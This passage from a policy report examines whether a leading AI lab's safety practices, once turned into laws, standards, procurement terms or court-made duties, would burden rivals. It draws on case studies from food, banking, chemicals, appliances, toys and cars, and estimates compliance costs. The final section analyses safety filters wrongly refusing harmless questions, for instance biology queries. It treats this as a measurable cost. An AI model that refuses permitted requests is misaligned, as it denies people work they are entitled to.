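Whether states could go further is still in dispute. As introduced, Section 9(b) would bar them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan released an outline that would instead make the federal rules a minimum and let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The original text would protect every developer, including the leader, from states that tighten their rules after seeing what a laboratory can do, a risk the leader would face in all 50 states under Trahan's outline.

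The bill went to two House committees, and its future depends on how it is rewritten. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to her changes. Her version would add disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Amodei's November essay also addressed recursive self-improvement but proposed a different remedy, a compulsory wait. Without drafts or correspondence connecting the two, their shared subject doesn't establish a link. If the present Congress ends in January without passing the bill, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

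### Standards bodies

Legislatures often leave technical details to others. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", and the FRONTIER Act has a similar clause about "widely-accepted" approaches. Neither text lists these practices. Whoever writes a respected standard can therefore influence what developers put in their frameworks and what auditors look for, without new legislation.

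The words "consensus" and "widely accepted" make this harder for one laboratory to exploit. A filter that only Anthropic uses isn't yet an industry consensus, however good it is, though it might already count as state of the art under the European Code.

The Frontier Model Forum is the body closest to the laboratories. Amazon and Meta joined its four founders in 2024. The Forum publishes papers on subjects such as the components of a safety framework, and these draw openly on what its members do. If an auditor used one of the papers to decide what the industry accepts, the members' practices would become a compliance check in a few easily documented steps. A developer outside the Forum could fairly object that it was being judged by the practices of six competitors rather than those of the whole industry.

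The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the American government's standards agency, NIST, tests models and develops voluntary guidance. Laboratories influence the center by giving it access to their models and commenting on its drafts, but civil servants decide what to publish. A company's comments on a draft are the best place to look for its influence, because a reader can compare the text before and after the comments.

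International standards involve more groups. ISO and IEC, two bodies whose members are national standards organisations, have a joint committee on AI. Experts from companies, universities and governments write the drafts, and the national members vote. The committee's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), which sets out how an organisation should manage AI through policies, risk assessments, named responsibilities and regular reviews. ISO has used the same structure for years in standards on other subjects, including information security, so the standard's having some resemblance to a laboratory's safety policy can be explained without a laboratory's influence.

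The European committees, CEN and CENELEC, have a joint group writing standards to support the AI Act. The group has power because a company that follows a standard the Commission has accepted is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duty. But the group's original assignment concerned "high-risk" uses of AI such as recruitment and credit scoring, in which many companies other than frontier laboratories have a stake.

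Some American advocates want an explicit process for turning company promises into official standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that federal agencies should be able to start a formal standard-setting process and hold companies to the result. It suggests that such standards could identify best practices "emerging from industry commitments". The proposal would benefit a laboratory that had published its commitments early, although the group aims to make developers safer and has no evident interest in any one laboratory's profits.

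Under a bill considered in California in 2026, a state agency would publish an "advanced safety standard" with criteria for AI systems that substantially exceed the minimum requirements, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A leading laboratory could use official recognition that it met such a standard to attract cautious customers, even if its rivals were not required to meet it.

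### Customers and insurers

A customer can impose a requirement much faster than a legislature can, because it only has to change its contract. The process usually starts with a questionnaire. A bank that wants to buy an AI model, for example, asks each supplier whether it has an outside certificate, a published safety framework or a report on the model's known weaknesses. Once one supplier has one, the bank has reason to think the others could too. After enough buyers have asked, a supplier without one starts to lose sales, although no law has changed.

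The model card has moved furthest from laboratory practice toward requirement. Google researchers proposed it in a 2019 paper as a short document that reports what a model is for and how well it performs on different groups of people. Laboratories adopted the format and later published longer versions called system cards. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to ask suppliers of language models for a model, system or data card, along with other documents. The request was meant to prevent political bias in the models agencies buy, a purpose the Google researchers had not had in mind.

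SB 53 refers to the same documents. A developer can meet the law's duty to publish a report with each new model by putting the required information in "a system card or model card". The legislature clearly borrowed this practice from the industry, because it used the industry's own names for the documents. The practice is also very easy to copy. A rival needs no licence or special equipment to write a card, though it does need to test its model before it has anything to report, and customers may notice if the card lacks detail.

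State purchasing could become more important if Congress limits state regulation. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have stopped states from adding certain duties for developers but preserved their procurement rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A state that couldn't require every developer to pass a particular test might still have refused to buy from developers that hadn't passed it. A developer can turn down a contract but must obey a law, so a purchasing condition costs a rival at most the sales it would have made to the state and to any other customer that copied the condition.

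Insurers can also set conditions for coverage, as they do when they require a factory to install sprinklers. For a laboratory's safeguard to spread through insurance, an insurer would have to believe that it reduced claims, offer better terms to developers that used it, and be able to check that they did. Insurers routinely do the last two, but the first is difficult for catastrophic risks. They have never paid a claim for the kind of harm a biological filter is meant to prevent, so they can't use past claims to calculate what the filter is worth.

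Some insurers have responded to AI by withdrawing coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. An exclusion makes an accident more expensive for the policyholder but doesn't specify which safeguard to use. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, instead links insurance for AI agents to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. This is much closer to the sprinkler model, but it is aimed mainly at businesses that sell or use agents, and the insurer writes the standard, not a frontier laboratory.

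### Courts and reasonable care

Courts can turn a precaution into a requirement even if most of an industry ignores it. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio broadcasts had forecast bad weather, but neither tug had a working receiver. The owners argued, in effect, that tug companies didn't generally supply radios.

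Judge Learned Hand held the tug owners liable even though he accepted that only one line had fitted its tugs with radio receivers as a matter of practice. A suitable set was available at small cost and would have warned the crews. He reasoned that an industry's usual practice is often good evidence of reasonable care, but a whole industry may be slow to adopt a new device, so the courts must make the final decision.

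The company that had installed radios showed the court that the precaution was practical. A laboratory that publishes an effective filter, with its test results and running costs, would likewise show that filtering is practical if a court were considering a rival that had no filter.

Hand later gave the reasoning a formula, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if

B < P × L

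where B is the burden of taking a precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Courts seldom calculate with it, but it shows what publication changes.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival's lack of a filter adds 0.2 percentage points to the annual chance of a disaster costing $10 billion. The expected loss is 0.002 × $10 billion, or $20 million a year. If the rival would have to invent a filter, at a cost of $30 million a year, going without one isn't careless by this test. If the leader then publishes its method and the cost drops to $12 million a year, going without a filter becomes careless, even though neither the danger nor any statute has changed.

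The burden includes blocking harmless questions, and publishing the filter does little to reduce that part. If refusals alone cost the rival $25 million a year in lost customers, it could still defend its choice. A court might also doubt every number in the calculation, particularly the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

The same logic makes this route a poor way to exclude competitors. A court is most likely to fault a rival for omitting a precaution that was cheap and available, and least likely to do so when the leader keeps the method secret or charges a lot for it, so the leader can't easily have both a court-made standard and a large cost advantage.

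The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, which many courts follow, treats a product's design as defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. An injured person normally has to show what the alternative was, and a published safeguard could serve as that alternative. However, courts still disagree about when software counts as a product.

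The new state laws leave room for negligence suits. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their own acts, while California's SB 53 contains no comparable statement, as Wilson Sonsini notes. SB 53 also provides that its duties add to those under other laws and don't limit existing rights or remedies. A victim could therefore bring an ordinary negligence claim and use the published frameworks of several developers as evidence of what precautions were possible. The California Legislature also included a finding that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, though a finding doesn't create a duty by itself.

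A plaintiff could use a laboratory's own policy against it in the same way. American courts generally don't treat a company's internal rules as the legal standard of care, since that would punish companies for holding themselves to high standards, but they often let a jury hear about those rules. A leading laboratory that published a strict safeguard and then dropped it would have to explain that decision to a jury that had just heard about the harm.

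Applying these cases to AI means predicting what judges will do. A court rules only after someone has been hurt and sued, and it would have to connect the injury to the missing safeguard even though a criminal had misused the model in between. Damages for the worst disasters might also exceed everything the developer owned. A rival that expects such a disaster to bankrupt it anyway has less reason to pay for a filter now, even if a court would clearly rule later that it should have.

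## What happened when firms in other industries did this

California's frontier AI law has been in force for less than a year, so it is too early to say whether it will drive any developer out of the market. Other industries have decades of evidence on who gains and who loses when a leading firm's safety practice becomes a requirement. The six cases below come from food, banking, chemicals, refrigerators, toys and cars. Each covers what the firm gave away or promoted, how it became a standard, who paid for it, and whether there is evidence that the firm meant to burden its competitors.

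### Food: Pillsbury's method and the meat packers

The American food company Pillsbury began making food for astronauts in 1959. Food makers normally looked for contamination by testing the finished product, which uses up the sample. *Happy 50th Birthday to HACCP* (Stier and Sperber, 2009) reports that making sure space food was safe this way took so much testing that little food was left to eat. Pillsbury and its partners at NASA and the US Army instead identified the points in production where something could go wrong and monitored those. The method became known as Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). A cannery using it would monitor the temperature and duration of heating, because underheated canned food can cause botulism.

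Pillsbury promoted HACCP for ordinary food after glass turned up in farina, a cereal often fed to infants. According to NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone*, the company presented the method at a national conference in 1971. That summer two people died of botulism from canned soup, and the canners' own trade association petitioned the Food and Drug Administration for regulations. The agency asked Pillsbury to train its inspectors, who spent 11 days in the classroom and 10 days evaluating canning plants. The agency published HACCP-based rules for canned food in 1973.

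Pillsbury therefore influenced the regulator directly, but there is little sign that it wanted to hurt other food companies. Sperber isn't a neutral witness, since he joined Pillsbury in 1972. But the company taught the method as well as promoting it, and the rule for meat came more than 20 years later, too late to have been part of any plausible plan.

The meat packers had a clearer commercial interest. In January 1993 the government was dealing with an outbreak of *E. coli* from hamburgers at the Jack in the Box restaurant chain, which killed four children and made more than 600 people ill. Meatingplace's *How Do Processors Spell Safety?* reported that the American Meat Institute had formally petitioned the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) to make HACCP compulsory. The institute was a trade association whose members later claimed to produce 95% of the country's beef, pork, lamb and veal.

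*Inspection Under the Microscope* (Krizner and Aylward, 1995) found that large and small meat companies disagreed about mandatory HACCP, a system for preventing food safety hazards. Cargill, one of the largest packers, supported the mandate, and its spokesman said the top packers already used HACCP. An association of smaller companies warned that the USDA's proposal could put 85% of small processors out of business.

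This looks like a careful leader promoting a rule that would burden its rivals, but the large packers objected to part of the rule. The American Meat Institute wanted HACCP to replace the government's visual inspection of every carcass, while the USDA proposed to require both. The industry then turned to Congress for more say over the rule. Carol Tucker Foreman, a consumer advocate, was unimpressed, telling the Los Angeles Times (1995) that industry leaders "asked for this change and they got it". IBP, another giant packer, wanted visual inspection to continue and left the institute partly for that reason.

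The Food Safety and Inspection Service issued the final rule, *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems*, in July 1996. Plants with 500 or more workers had until January 1998 to adopt HACCP, and the smallest had until January 2000.

### What the meat rule cost

*Meat and Poultry Plants' Food Safety Investments* (Ollinger, Moore and Chandran, 2004) uses a USDA survey answered by 996 of the 1,725 plants that received it. The table compares the average plant in the smallest fifth with the average plant in the largest fifth, in cents per pound of meat.

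| Type of plant | Yearly cost, smallest | Yearly cost, largest | Investment, smallest | Investment, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cattle slaughter | 2.3 | 0.8 | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| Hog slaughter | 1.6 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| Poultry slaughter | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Cooked meat | 1.8 | 0.5 | 7.9 | 1.9 |
| Raw meat processing | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

The smallest plants' yearly costs per pound were about three to six times those of the largest. A lack of earlier hazard controls explained only part of this gap. Smaller cattle plants that already had a system for controlling hazards paid 2.0 cents a pound each year, which was more than the 1.6 cents paid by larger cattle plants without one. Smaller cattle plants without a system paid 3.6 cents. However, only 10 of the smaller plants in this comparison had earlier controls. *The Impact of HACCP on Costs and Product Exit* (Hooker, Nayga and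 Siebert, 2002) also found that very small plants had higher compliance costs, even after allowing for scale.

The method was free, but applying it cost money because a HACCP plan has to fit a particular production line. General Mills, which now owns Pillsbury, makes Honey Nut Cheerios at three North American plants and has a separate plan for each. A small meat plant that makes ten kinds of sausage has to do a lot of analysis and spread the cost over relatively few pounds of sausage.

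The large packers probably gained little from higher prices. In the basic model of raising rivals' costs, the small firms' costs push up the market price. But in the meat industry, the giant plants set the price of ordinary cuts, and their costs hardly rose. Ollinger and colleagues estimate that HACCP added about a third of a cent per pound to the cost of beef or poultry. Small plants selling specialities could charge more, but those competing with the giants on ordinary cuts had to accept lower profits, change products or close. So any large gain for the packers would have had to come from small plants closing.

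### How many plants closed

*Exit of Meat Slaughter Plants During Implementation of the PR/HACCP Regulations* (Muth, Karns and colleagues, 2002) counted federally inspected plants that started or stopped slaughtering red meat. Of the 639 very small plants (fewer than 10 workers or less than $2.5 million in sales) in business in 1993, 80 (12.5%) had stopped by 1996. Of the 609 in business in 1996, 121 (19.9%) had stopped by early 2000.

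The second period had more closures partly because it was longer. If the periods lasted three and four years, the exit rate rose only from about 4.2% to 5.0% a year. More very small plants also opened in the second period, 79 compared with 50 in the first, so their number fell by about 10 a year both before and during the change.

Small plants close more often than large ones in any period, so Muth, Wohlgenant and Karns (2007), in *Did the Pathogen Reduction and Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points Regulation...*, compared closures before, during and after the rule's introduction. Small and very small meat plants were more likely to close during the introduction than before it, and less likely to close afterwards. The rule may have hastened the closure of some plants that were already struggling. The effect on small poultry plants during the introduction was slight.

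The warning about 85% of small processors now looks greatly exaggerated, although it concerned an earlier proposal and a broader group of businesses. Muth and colleagues' interviews for the 2002 study suggest one reason. Compared with large plants, the smallest plants thought the rule required fewer changes. They often gave an existing employee, frequently the owner, about an hour of extra duties a day, while some large plants hired as many as 20 quality-control workers. But many small plants also stopped making seasonal and ethnic products because each would have needed its own plan, so customers lost those products even where the plant survived.

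The public probably gained overall. Ollinger and colleagues estimate that the industry spent $380 million a year on compliance, plus $570 million on long-term investments. An earlier USDA study had forecast that less illness would save $1.9 billion a year. NASA notes that the actual effect on illness is hard to measure because health authorities became better at detecting outbreaks over the same period.

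### Banking: J.P. Morgan's RiskMetrics

In October 1994 the American bank J.P. Morgan gave away its method for measuring its own trading risk. The release, RiskMetrics, consisted of a 50-page technical document and free data on about 20 markets, according to MSCI's *Return to RiskMetrics*. The method calculates value at risk, the loss a bank expects to exceed only rarely over a set period. A one-day value at risk of $10 million at 95% confidence means the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in 20.

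At the time, the Basel Committee, in which banking supervisors from the major economies agree on common rules, was deciding how much capital banks should hold against trading losses. It had proposed fixed formulas in April 1993, and banks objected. In April 1995, it agreed to let banks use their own models, which *Landmark development*, in the magazine *Risk*, calls "a dramatic departure" from the first plan. FX Markets' *Basle Committee Revises Market-Risk Proposals Allowing Use Of Banks' Risk-Measurement Models* reported that the committee had taken account of complaints about inflexibility. The committee issued the final version in January 1996, for national supervisors to apply by the end of 1997 (Basle Committee on Banking Supervision, 1996).

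RiskMetrics came out between the two proposals. FX Markets' *Market Hails Morgan Release Of Risk Management System* reported that observers thought it fitted well with central bankers' ideas about disclosing risk. RiskMetrics may have helped, but J.P. Morgan's chairman had also led a 1993 study by the Group of Thirty, a body of financiers and officials, that recommended value at risk. Other large banks already had their own models.

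The committee required at least a year of price data, while the standard RiskMetrics settings for daily trading gave most weight to the previous few weeks. A bank that copied the free method unchanged would therefore not have met the rule.

Banks without an approved model had to use a standard formula, which usually required them to hold more capital. A model was expensive to build and run whatever the bank's size, so large banks benefited most from having the choice. But the free release made a model cheaper for everyone else, which is evidence against a plan to burden rivals. J.P. Morgan also had a commercial motive, since users wanted improvements and advice. It turned the business into a separate company in 1998, and MSCI bought that company in 2010 for $1.55 billion.

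The measure's flaws spread along with it. Value at risk doesn't estimate how much a bank will lose on the one day in 20 when losses exceed the limit. RiskMetrics also relied on a bell curve, which makes extreme losses look rarer than they are, and on recent prices, which make markets look safe after a calm spell. When many banks measure risk in similar ways, a sudden fall in prices can lead them all to sell at once, which pushes prices down further.

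During the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, losses at several large banks exceeded their value at risk far more often than their models predicted. Banks had developed many versions of the measure by then, so it would be unfair to blame RiskMetrics for this. In 2016 the Basel Committee agreed to replace value at risk in its capital rules for trading with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days.

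### Chemicals: DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont was a major producer of CFCs, chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere and were used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to limit CFCs. DuPont promoted the limits but did not give away its replacement chemicals, because it hoped to sell them.

Puller presents the case that DuPont had a strategic motive for supporting the treaty. Smaller manufacturers had entered the CFC market and pushed down prices. DuPont spent more than $400 million on substitutes, and Britain's ICI also invested heavily, while the smaller producers were far behind. DuPont later announced that it would begin its phase-out a year early. The head of the United Nations Environment Programme said that the difficulty in the negotiations was "all who was going to gain an edge over who".

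Edward Parson, who wrote the detailed history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), is among those who doubt that DuPont supported controls because it had a lead in substitutes. The order of events gives them some support. DuPont resisted regulation for more than a decade after scientists raised the alarm in 1974, and largely stopped researching substitutes around 1980. It began to support international limits in 1986, when American companies feared a national law that would not bind their foreign competitors.

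Even after the treaty, DuPont didn't immediately support a ban. In early March 1988, its chief executive told three senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month an international scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

DuPont stopped its research, so it probably had no long-standing plan to profit from a ban. It could still have seen an opportunity after 1986, and its fear of a national law was itself a concern about competitors' costs. But wanting foreign rivals to face the same limits is closer to seeking equal terms than to trying to shut them out. The treaty did raise costs for producers without substitutes and for customers who had to replace equipment. Independent measurements of the ozone layer give good reason to think those costs were worthwhile.

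### Refrigerators: Whirlpool

Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter efficiency rules, which would have been more expensive for less innovative manufacturers to meet. Puller's evidence about Whirlpool's aims comes from a vice-president of Maytag, a competitor, who said that Whirlpool believed regulations "can be used to their competitive advantage".

Maytag had reason to portray Whirlpool's campaign in this way, but Whirlpool also had a legitimate complaint. Manufacturers, electricity companies and environmental groups had jointly proposed a standard that was due to start in 1998, and Whirlpool had spent money preparing for it. In 1997 the government postponed the standard to 2001. Whirlpool may have objected because of what it had spent, not because it hoped to ruin its rivals, though the delay did give them time to catch up.

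A company's view of a rule may also just reflect what it sells. In the 1980s, Chrysler, which had already dropped many of its large cars, favoured a stricter fuel economy standard that General Motors and Ford opposed.

Puller reports that the Department of Energy was concerned that a standard set at the level of the most efficient firm could raise antitrust problems. American law requires the attorney general to assess in writing whether a proposed appliance standard is likely to reduce competition. Refrigerator standards also have an easily calculated benefit, since buyers who pay more for an efficient model save on electricity.

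### Toys: Mattel and the cost of a test

Mattel, the largest American toy maker, recalled millions of toys in 2007, some because of lead paint and many more because small magnets could come loose. That September the industry's trade association asked the federal government to require safety testing. In August 2008 Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, which tightened limits on lead and required makers of children's products to have them tested by independent laboratories.

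A laboratory charges about the same to test a toy whether its maker sells a hundred or a million. A $500 test (an invented figure) adds $5 to the cost of each toy if the maker sells 100, and a twentieth of a cent if it sells a million. Small workshops had caused few of the recalls. Many of these workshops made a wide range of toys in small numbers, and each type of toy might need its own tests.

The Act also allowed a manufacturer to use its own laboratory if the Consumer Product Safety Commission was satisfied that managers couldn't influence the results. In 2009 the commission approved laboratories owned by Mattel, whose recalls had helped bring about the law. Mattel could then do its own testing, while family workshops had to pay outside laboratories.

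Small makers formed the Handmade Toy Alliance to campaign for changes, and they got some. The commission postponed many of the testing requirements. In 2011 Congress let businesses with no more than $1 million in sales avoid some outside tests on products they made in quantities of up to 7,500 a year. These businesses still had to meet the safety limits, and tests for the most serious hazards, such as lead paint, remained compulsory.

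Mattel lobbied and then benefited, which is the main evidence that it intended to burden small makers. But it also had an obvious reason to want a government guarantee of safety, because parents had just learned that toys from a famous brand could contain lead. Whatever Mattel intended, the original law came close to excluding small makers from the market. The 2011 amendment shows that Congress could reduce the burden on them without dropping the limit on lead.

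### Cars: Volvo's seat belt

Volvo began fitting the three-point seat belt, designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin, in 1959. It patented the design but let other manufacturers use it without charge. (The oil company Unocal did the opposite with a patented petrol recipe, collecting royalties after California's rules had come to require it.)

Volvo also published evidence that the belt worked. In 1967 Bohlin presented a study of 28,000 accidents, which found that no one wearing the belt had died at speeds below about 60 miles an hour. The United States required shoulder belts in the front seats of new cars from 1968, and other countries adopted their own rules.

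The seat belt is the clearest example of levelling among the six cases. A belt costs roughly the same for each car, and a small manufacturer could fit one as easily as a large one. Volvo gained a reputation for safety, and belt laws removed the small saving rivals had made by leaving belts out. There is no good evidence that those laws forced a competitor out of business or that Volvo wanted them to.

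### What studies of whole industries found

Famous cases are a biased sample because people are more likely to write about a rule when a company appears to have profited from it. Economists have therefore also looked for gains and losses across whole industries.

In a 1982 article, Michael Maloney and Robert McCormick used share prices to estimate how environmental rules affected existing producers. If the stock market rises by 1% on the day of a new rule and textile shares that normally move with it rise by 3%, investors apparently think the rule is worth an extra 2% to textile companies. Maloney and McCormick looked at limits on cotton dust in textile mills and at a 1973 Supreme Court decision that made it harder to build new smelters in places with clean air, and concluded that existing producers gained in both cases. Hughes, Magat and Ricks disputed the cotton-dust result in 1986 after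 following the rule through more of its stages. Share prices also reflect everything else investors learn on the same day, and a gain for a whole industry doesn't show which firms within it gained.

*Predation through Regulation* (1987), by Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas, describes two ways a rule can favour one firm over another. Compliance may cost some firms more even when officials treat everyone alike, or officials may enforce the rule more strictly against some firms. Bartel and Thomas used data on American manufacturing from the 1970s to estimate how workplace safety and environmental rules affected wages and profits, and separated the direct cost of compliance from the advantage a firm gains when its competitors pay more. They found that the rules tended to favour large firms and those in the older industrial regions of the north, at the expense of small firms and those in the south.

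Other research on size is mixed. Ollinger and colleagues cite a 1984 study by Peter Pashigian, who found that environmental regulation favoured large factories over small ones. But Becker, Pasurka and Shadbegian (2013) found that larger American plants generally spent more on pollution control per unit of output. Exemptions and lighter enforcement for small plants could explain the difference. The effect of a rule on small firms therefore depends on how officials apply it as well as on its wording.

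None of these studies measures what companies intended. A rule may help a large firm that opposed it, or hurt a small firm even though no competitor asked for it.

### What separated public gain from exclusion

The seat belt and the toy test both protected people from danger, but they affected competitors differently. A carmaker's total spending on belts rises with each car it sells, while a toy test costs the same for a small batch as for a large one, so it adds more to the cost of each toy in a small batch. Publishing a method doesn't remove this disadvantage for small producers if each firm has to spend time and money fitting the method to its own products, as HACCP shows.

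Small firms did better when officials adjusted the rule for them. The USDA gave the smallest meat plants two more years to comply, and Congress eventually exempted small toy makers from some tests. These adjustments carry a risk, since contaminated meat is just as dangerous when it comes from a small plant.

Independent evidence of danger also helped. An international panel measured the damage to the ozone layer. If the evidence had come only from DuPont, which stood to gain, a government would have had much more reason to suspect a commercial motive.

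Each case resembles a different part of AI safety policy:

| Case | Closest AI practice | Important difference |
|---|---|---|
| HACCP | Frontier safety policies, in which each developer writes its own plan | The meat rule covered thousands of small plants, while AI laws so far apply mainly to a few large developers |
| RiskMetrics | A published test that many developers use | Banks with approved models could hold less capital, while AI developers have no comparable reward |
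| DuPont | Anthropic's request for compulsory delays | Scientists could measure ozone loss, but not the chance of an AI catastrophe |
| Whirlpool | Support for requiring a filter the developer already uses | Efficient refrigerators save their buyers money, while filters mainly protect other people |
| Mattel | Tests that a large developer can do itself and a small one must buy | Laboratories know how to test for lead, while tests of AI models are still changing |
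| Volvo | A free safeguard such as SynthID Text | A belt works in much the same way in any car, while a filter may need rebuilding for each model |

HACCP is probably the closest match for current AI laws, because both require companies to identify dangers and write their own plans for controlling them. The meat industry's experience is a reason to distrust early estimates of what such a rule will cost. The Food Safety and Inspection Service predicted that HACCP would cost the industry $76 million to $89 million a year, but the survey later put the cost at $380 million a year. Ollinger and colleagues, who give an even lower figure for the agency's prediction, say it left out the wages of the extra workers plants had to hire. An official estimating the cost of an AI safety rule could easily make the same mistake by counting the hours needed to write a framework but not the hours needed to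 carry it out.

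## Estimating what AI rivals actually pay

The paperwork required by the new state laws probably costs a frontier developer a few million dollars a year. That is trivial for a company with billions in revenue but noticeable for one just above the laws' $500 million revenue threshold. Running a safeguard on every answer can cost far more, and so can losing customers who dislike the safeguard. An estimate should therefore separate the cost of documenting safety work from the cost of doing it.

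### Listing the duties

New York's law makes a convenient list, because California and Illinois ask for much the same things. According to the text from the New York State Senate, a large frontier developer has to:

- write a framework covering ten subjects, and review it every year;
- publish a report with each new model, summarising its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators;
- send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from models used inside the company, normally every three months;
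- renew a statement of its owners and contacts every two years;
- report critical incidents within 72 hours;
- pay a share of the regulator's running costs.

Illinois adds a yearly audit. A company can use one framework in all three states with small changes, so complying with all three laws costs much less than three times as much as complying with one.

Almost none of this work grows with the number of customers, so these are mostly fixed costs. A developer's share of the regulator's costs may be fixed or may depend on its size, because the law says developers pay "pro rata" but doesn't say in proportion to what. Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and ten developers qualify. An equal split would charge each of them $1 million, while a split by revenue would charge the smallest a few thousand dollars if the others were far larger. Small developers therefore have reason to care how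 the state settles this when it writes its rules.

The next step is to subtract what each company would have spent on the safeguard anyway. The remainder is the cost the law adds, which determines whether the leader profits from the law. Judging whether the law excludes rivals requires comparing what each company pays for the safeguard in total, as with the taxi firms' brake checks.

### What the published estimates assume

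The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the most detailed estimate of compliance costs for general-purpose models. It puts them at 1.34% of the investment in a model trained with 10^24 calculations, and 0.07% for one trained with 10^26. These figures are based on a European Parliament draft that was stricter than the other texts then under negotiation, and they predate the final Code of Practice.

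For the smaller model, the estimate has three parts:

- **Internal evaluation, about €362,500.** Five extra employees work for three months at San Francisco salaries, two of them as specialist testers on €424,906 a year.
- **External evaluation, about €101,000.** Experts charge $3,000 a day, and one model in ten fails and needs a second evaluation.
- **Documents and quality management, €360,000.** This stays the same for a model of any size.

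For the larger model, employees work longer, the outside evaluation is stricter and nine in ten models fail the first time. The total rises only from about €0.8 million to €1.4 million, while the investment in the model rises from €61 million to €2 billion. The total falls as a percentage of investment mainly because training costs so much more.

The Future Society called these costs negligible and used them to argue for stricter rules. Its calculation excludes the cost of work developers had already done, which is reasonable for measuring the cost a law adds. It also excludes the cost of fixing whatever the evaluations find, running filters, and delaying a release.

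Opponents of regulation have produced estimates too. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked leading chatbots to read the RAISE Act and predict how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. They predicted between 1,070 and 2,810 hours in the first year and between 280 and 1,600 in each later year. Even the highest figure is less than two full-time employees work in a year. Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence, though, and the bill they read in June 2025 still required audits.

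Official estimates may be no more accurate. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, in which Rinehart had tried the same method, also describes a proposed federal rule that would have required developers of advanced models to report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department expected this to take up to 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or 333 hours each if there were 15. Three business groups replied that this was far too low. They had an interest in a high figure, but a 2018 review by Congress's auditors had found large errors in official estimates, including one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

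*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites two higher estimates. The European Commission forecast that its AI Act would add 6% to 10% to the cost of developing a system, and a study for the Commission put the figure as high as 17%. Both estimates are for "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, so neither applies to a frontier developer's general-purpose model.

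### A large developer and one near the threshold

Suppose two developers each release one model a year that took more than 10^26 calculations to train. One has revenue of $20 billion and the other $510 million.

Rinehart's highest figure for the framework and reports is 2,810 hours. At $395 an hour for a contract engineer, the highest rate in his earlier article, that comes to $1.1 million. The Future Society's figure for evaluating and documenting a model is €1.4 million, or about $1.5 million at the exchange rate it used. A further $1 million for the Illinois audit is an invented figure. The total of about $3.6 million is likely to be high because it probably counts some of the same work twice.

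| Yearly cost | Amount | Share of $20 billion | Share of $510 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework and reports | $1.1 million | 0.006% | 0.22% |
| Evaluating and documenting one model | $1.5 million | 0.008% | 0.30% |
| Audit (invented price) | $1.0 million | 0.005% | 0.20% |
| Total | $3.6 million | 0.02% | 0.7% |

The smaller developer pays about 0.7% of its revenue, roughly 39 times the larger developer's share. Fixed costs would be expected to produce such a gap, but 0.7% is unlikely to close a company that can afford to train a frontier model. If the estimate is five times too low, roughly the error in the government's forecast for meat plants, the smaller developer would pay $18 million, or 3.6% of its revenue, which could affect whether investors back it.

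A third developer with revenue of $490 million would avoid almost all of this.

### What a filter costs to run

Anthropic is unusual in having published how much extra computing a safeguard needs. The first version of its classifiers used one filter on users' requests and another on the model's answers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that running the model with these filters took 23.7% more computing than running it without them. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

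The next version increases computing by about 1%, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) explains how the company achieved this. Anthropic first replaced the two filters with one that read the question and the answer together, which caught more but increased computing by 50%. It then added a probe, a small program that looks for signs of dangerous content in the internal numbers a model produces, and normally discards, as it writes an answer. The probe needs much less computing than the classifier, so it screens every conversation and sends only the suspicious ones to the classifier. In a month of real use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

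*Constitutional Classifiers++*, the accompanying paper, reports a 40-fold reduction in computing, but that is relative to the compute-heavy combined filter. Relative to the original version, the reduction is about 24-fold. The 1% figure is also Anthropic's estimate for Claude Opus 4.0, a large model. On a smaller model, the second classifier could use a larger share of the computing.

An average refusal rate can understate how often a laboratory wrongly refuses the customers it is most likely to lose. Suppose 1% of harmless questions are about biology and all the wrongful refusals are of those questions. If 0.05% of all harmless questions are refused, then 5% of the biology questions are, and a biologist who asks 20 a day is refused about once a day.

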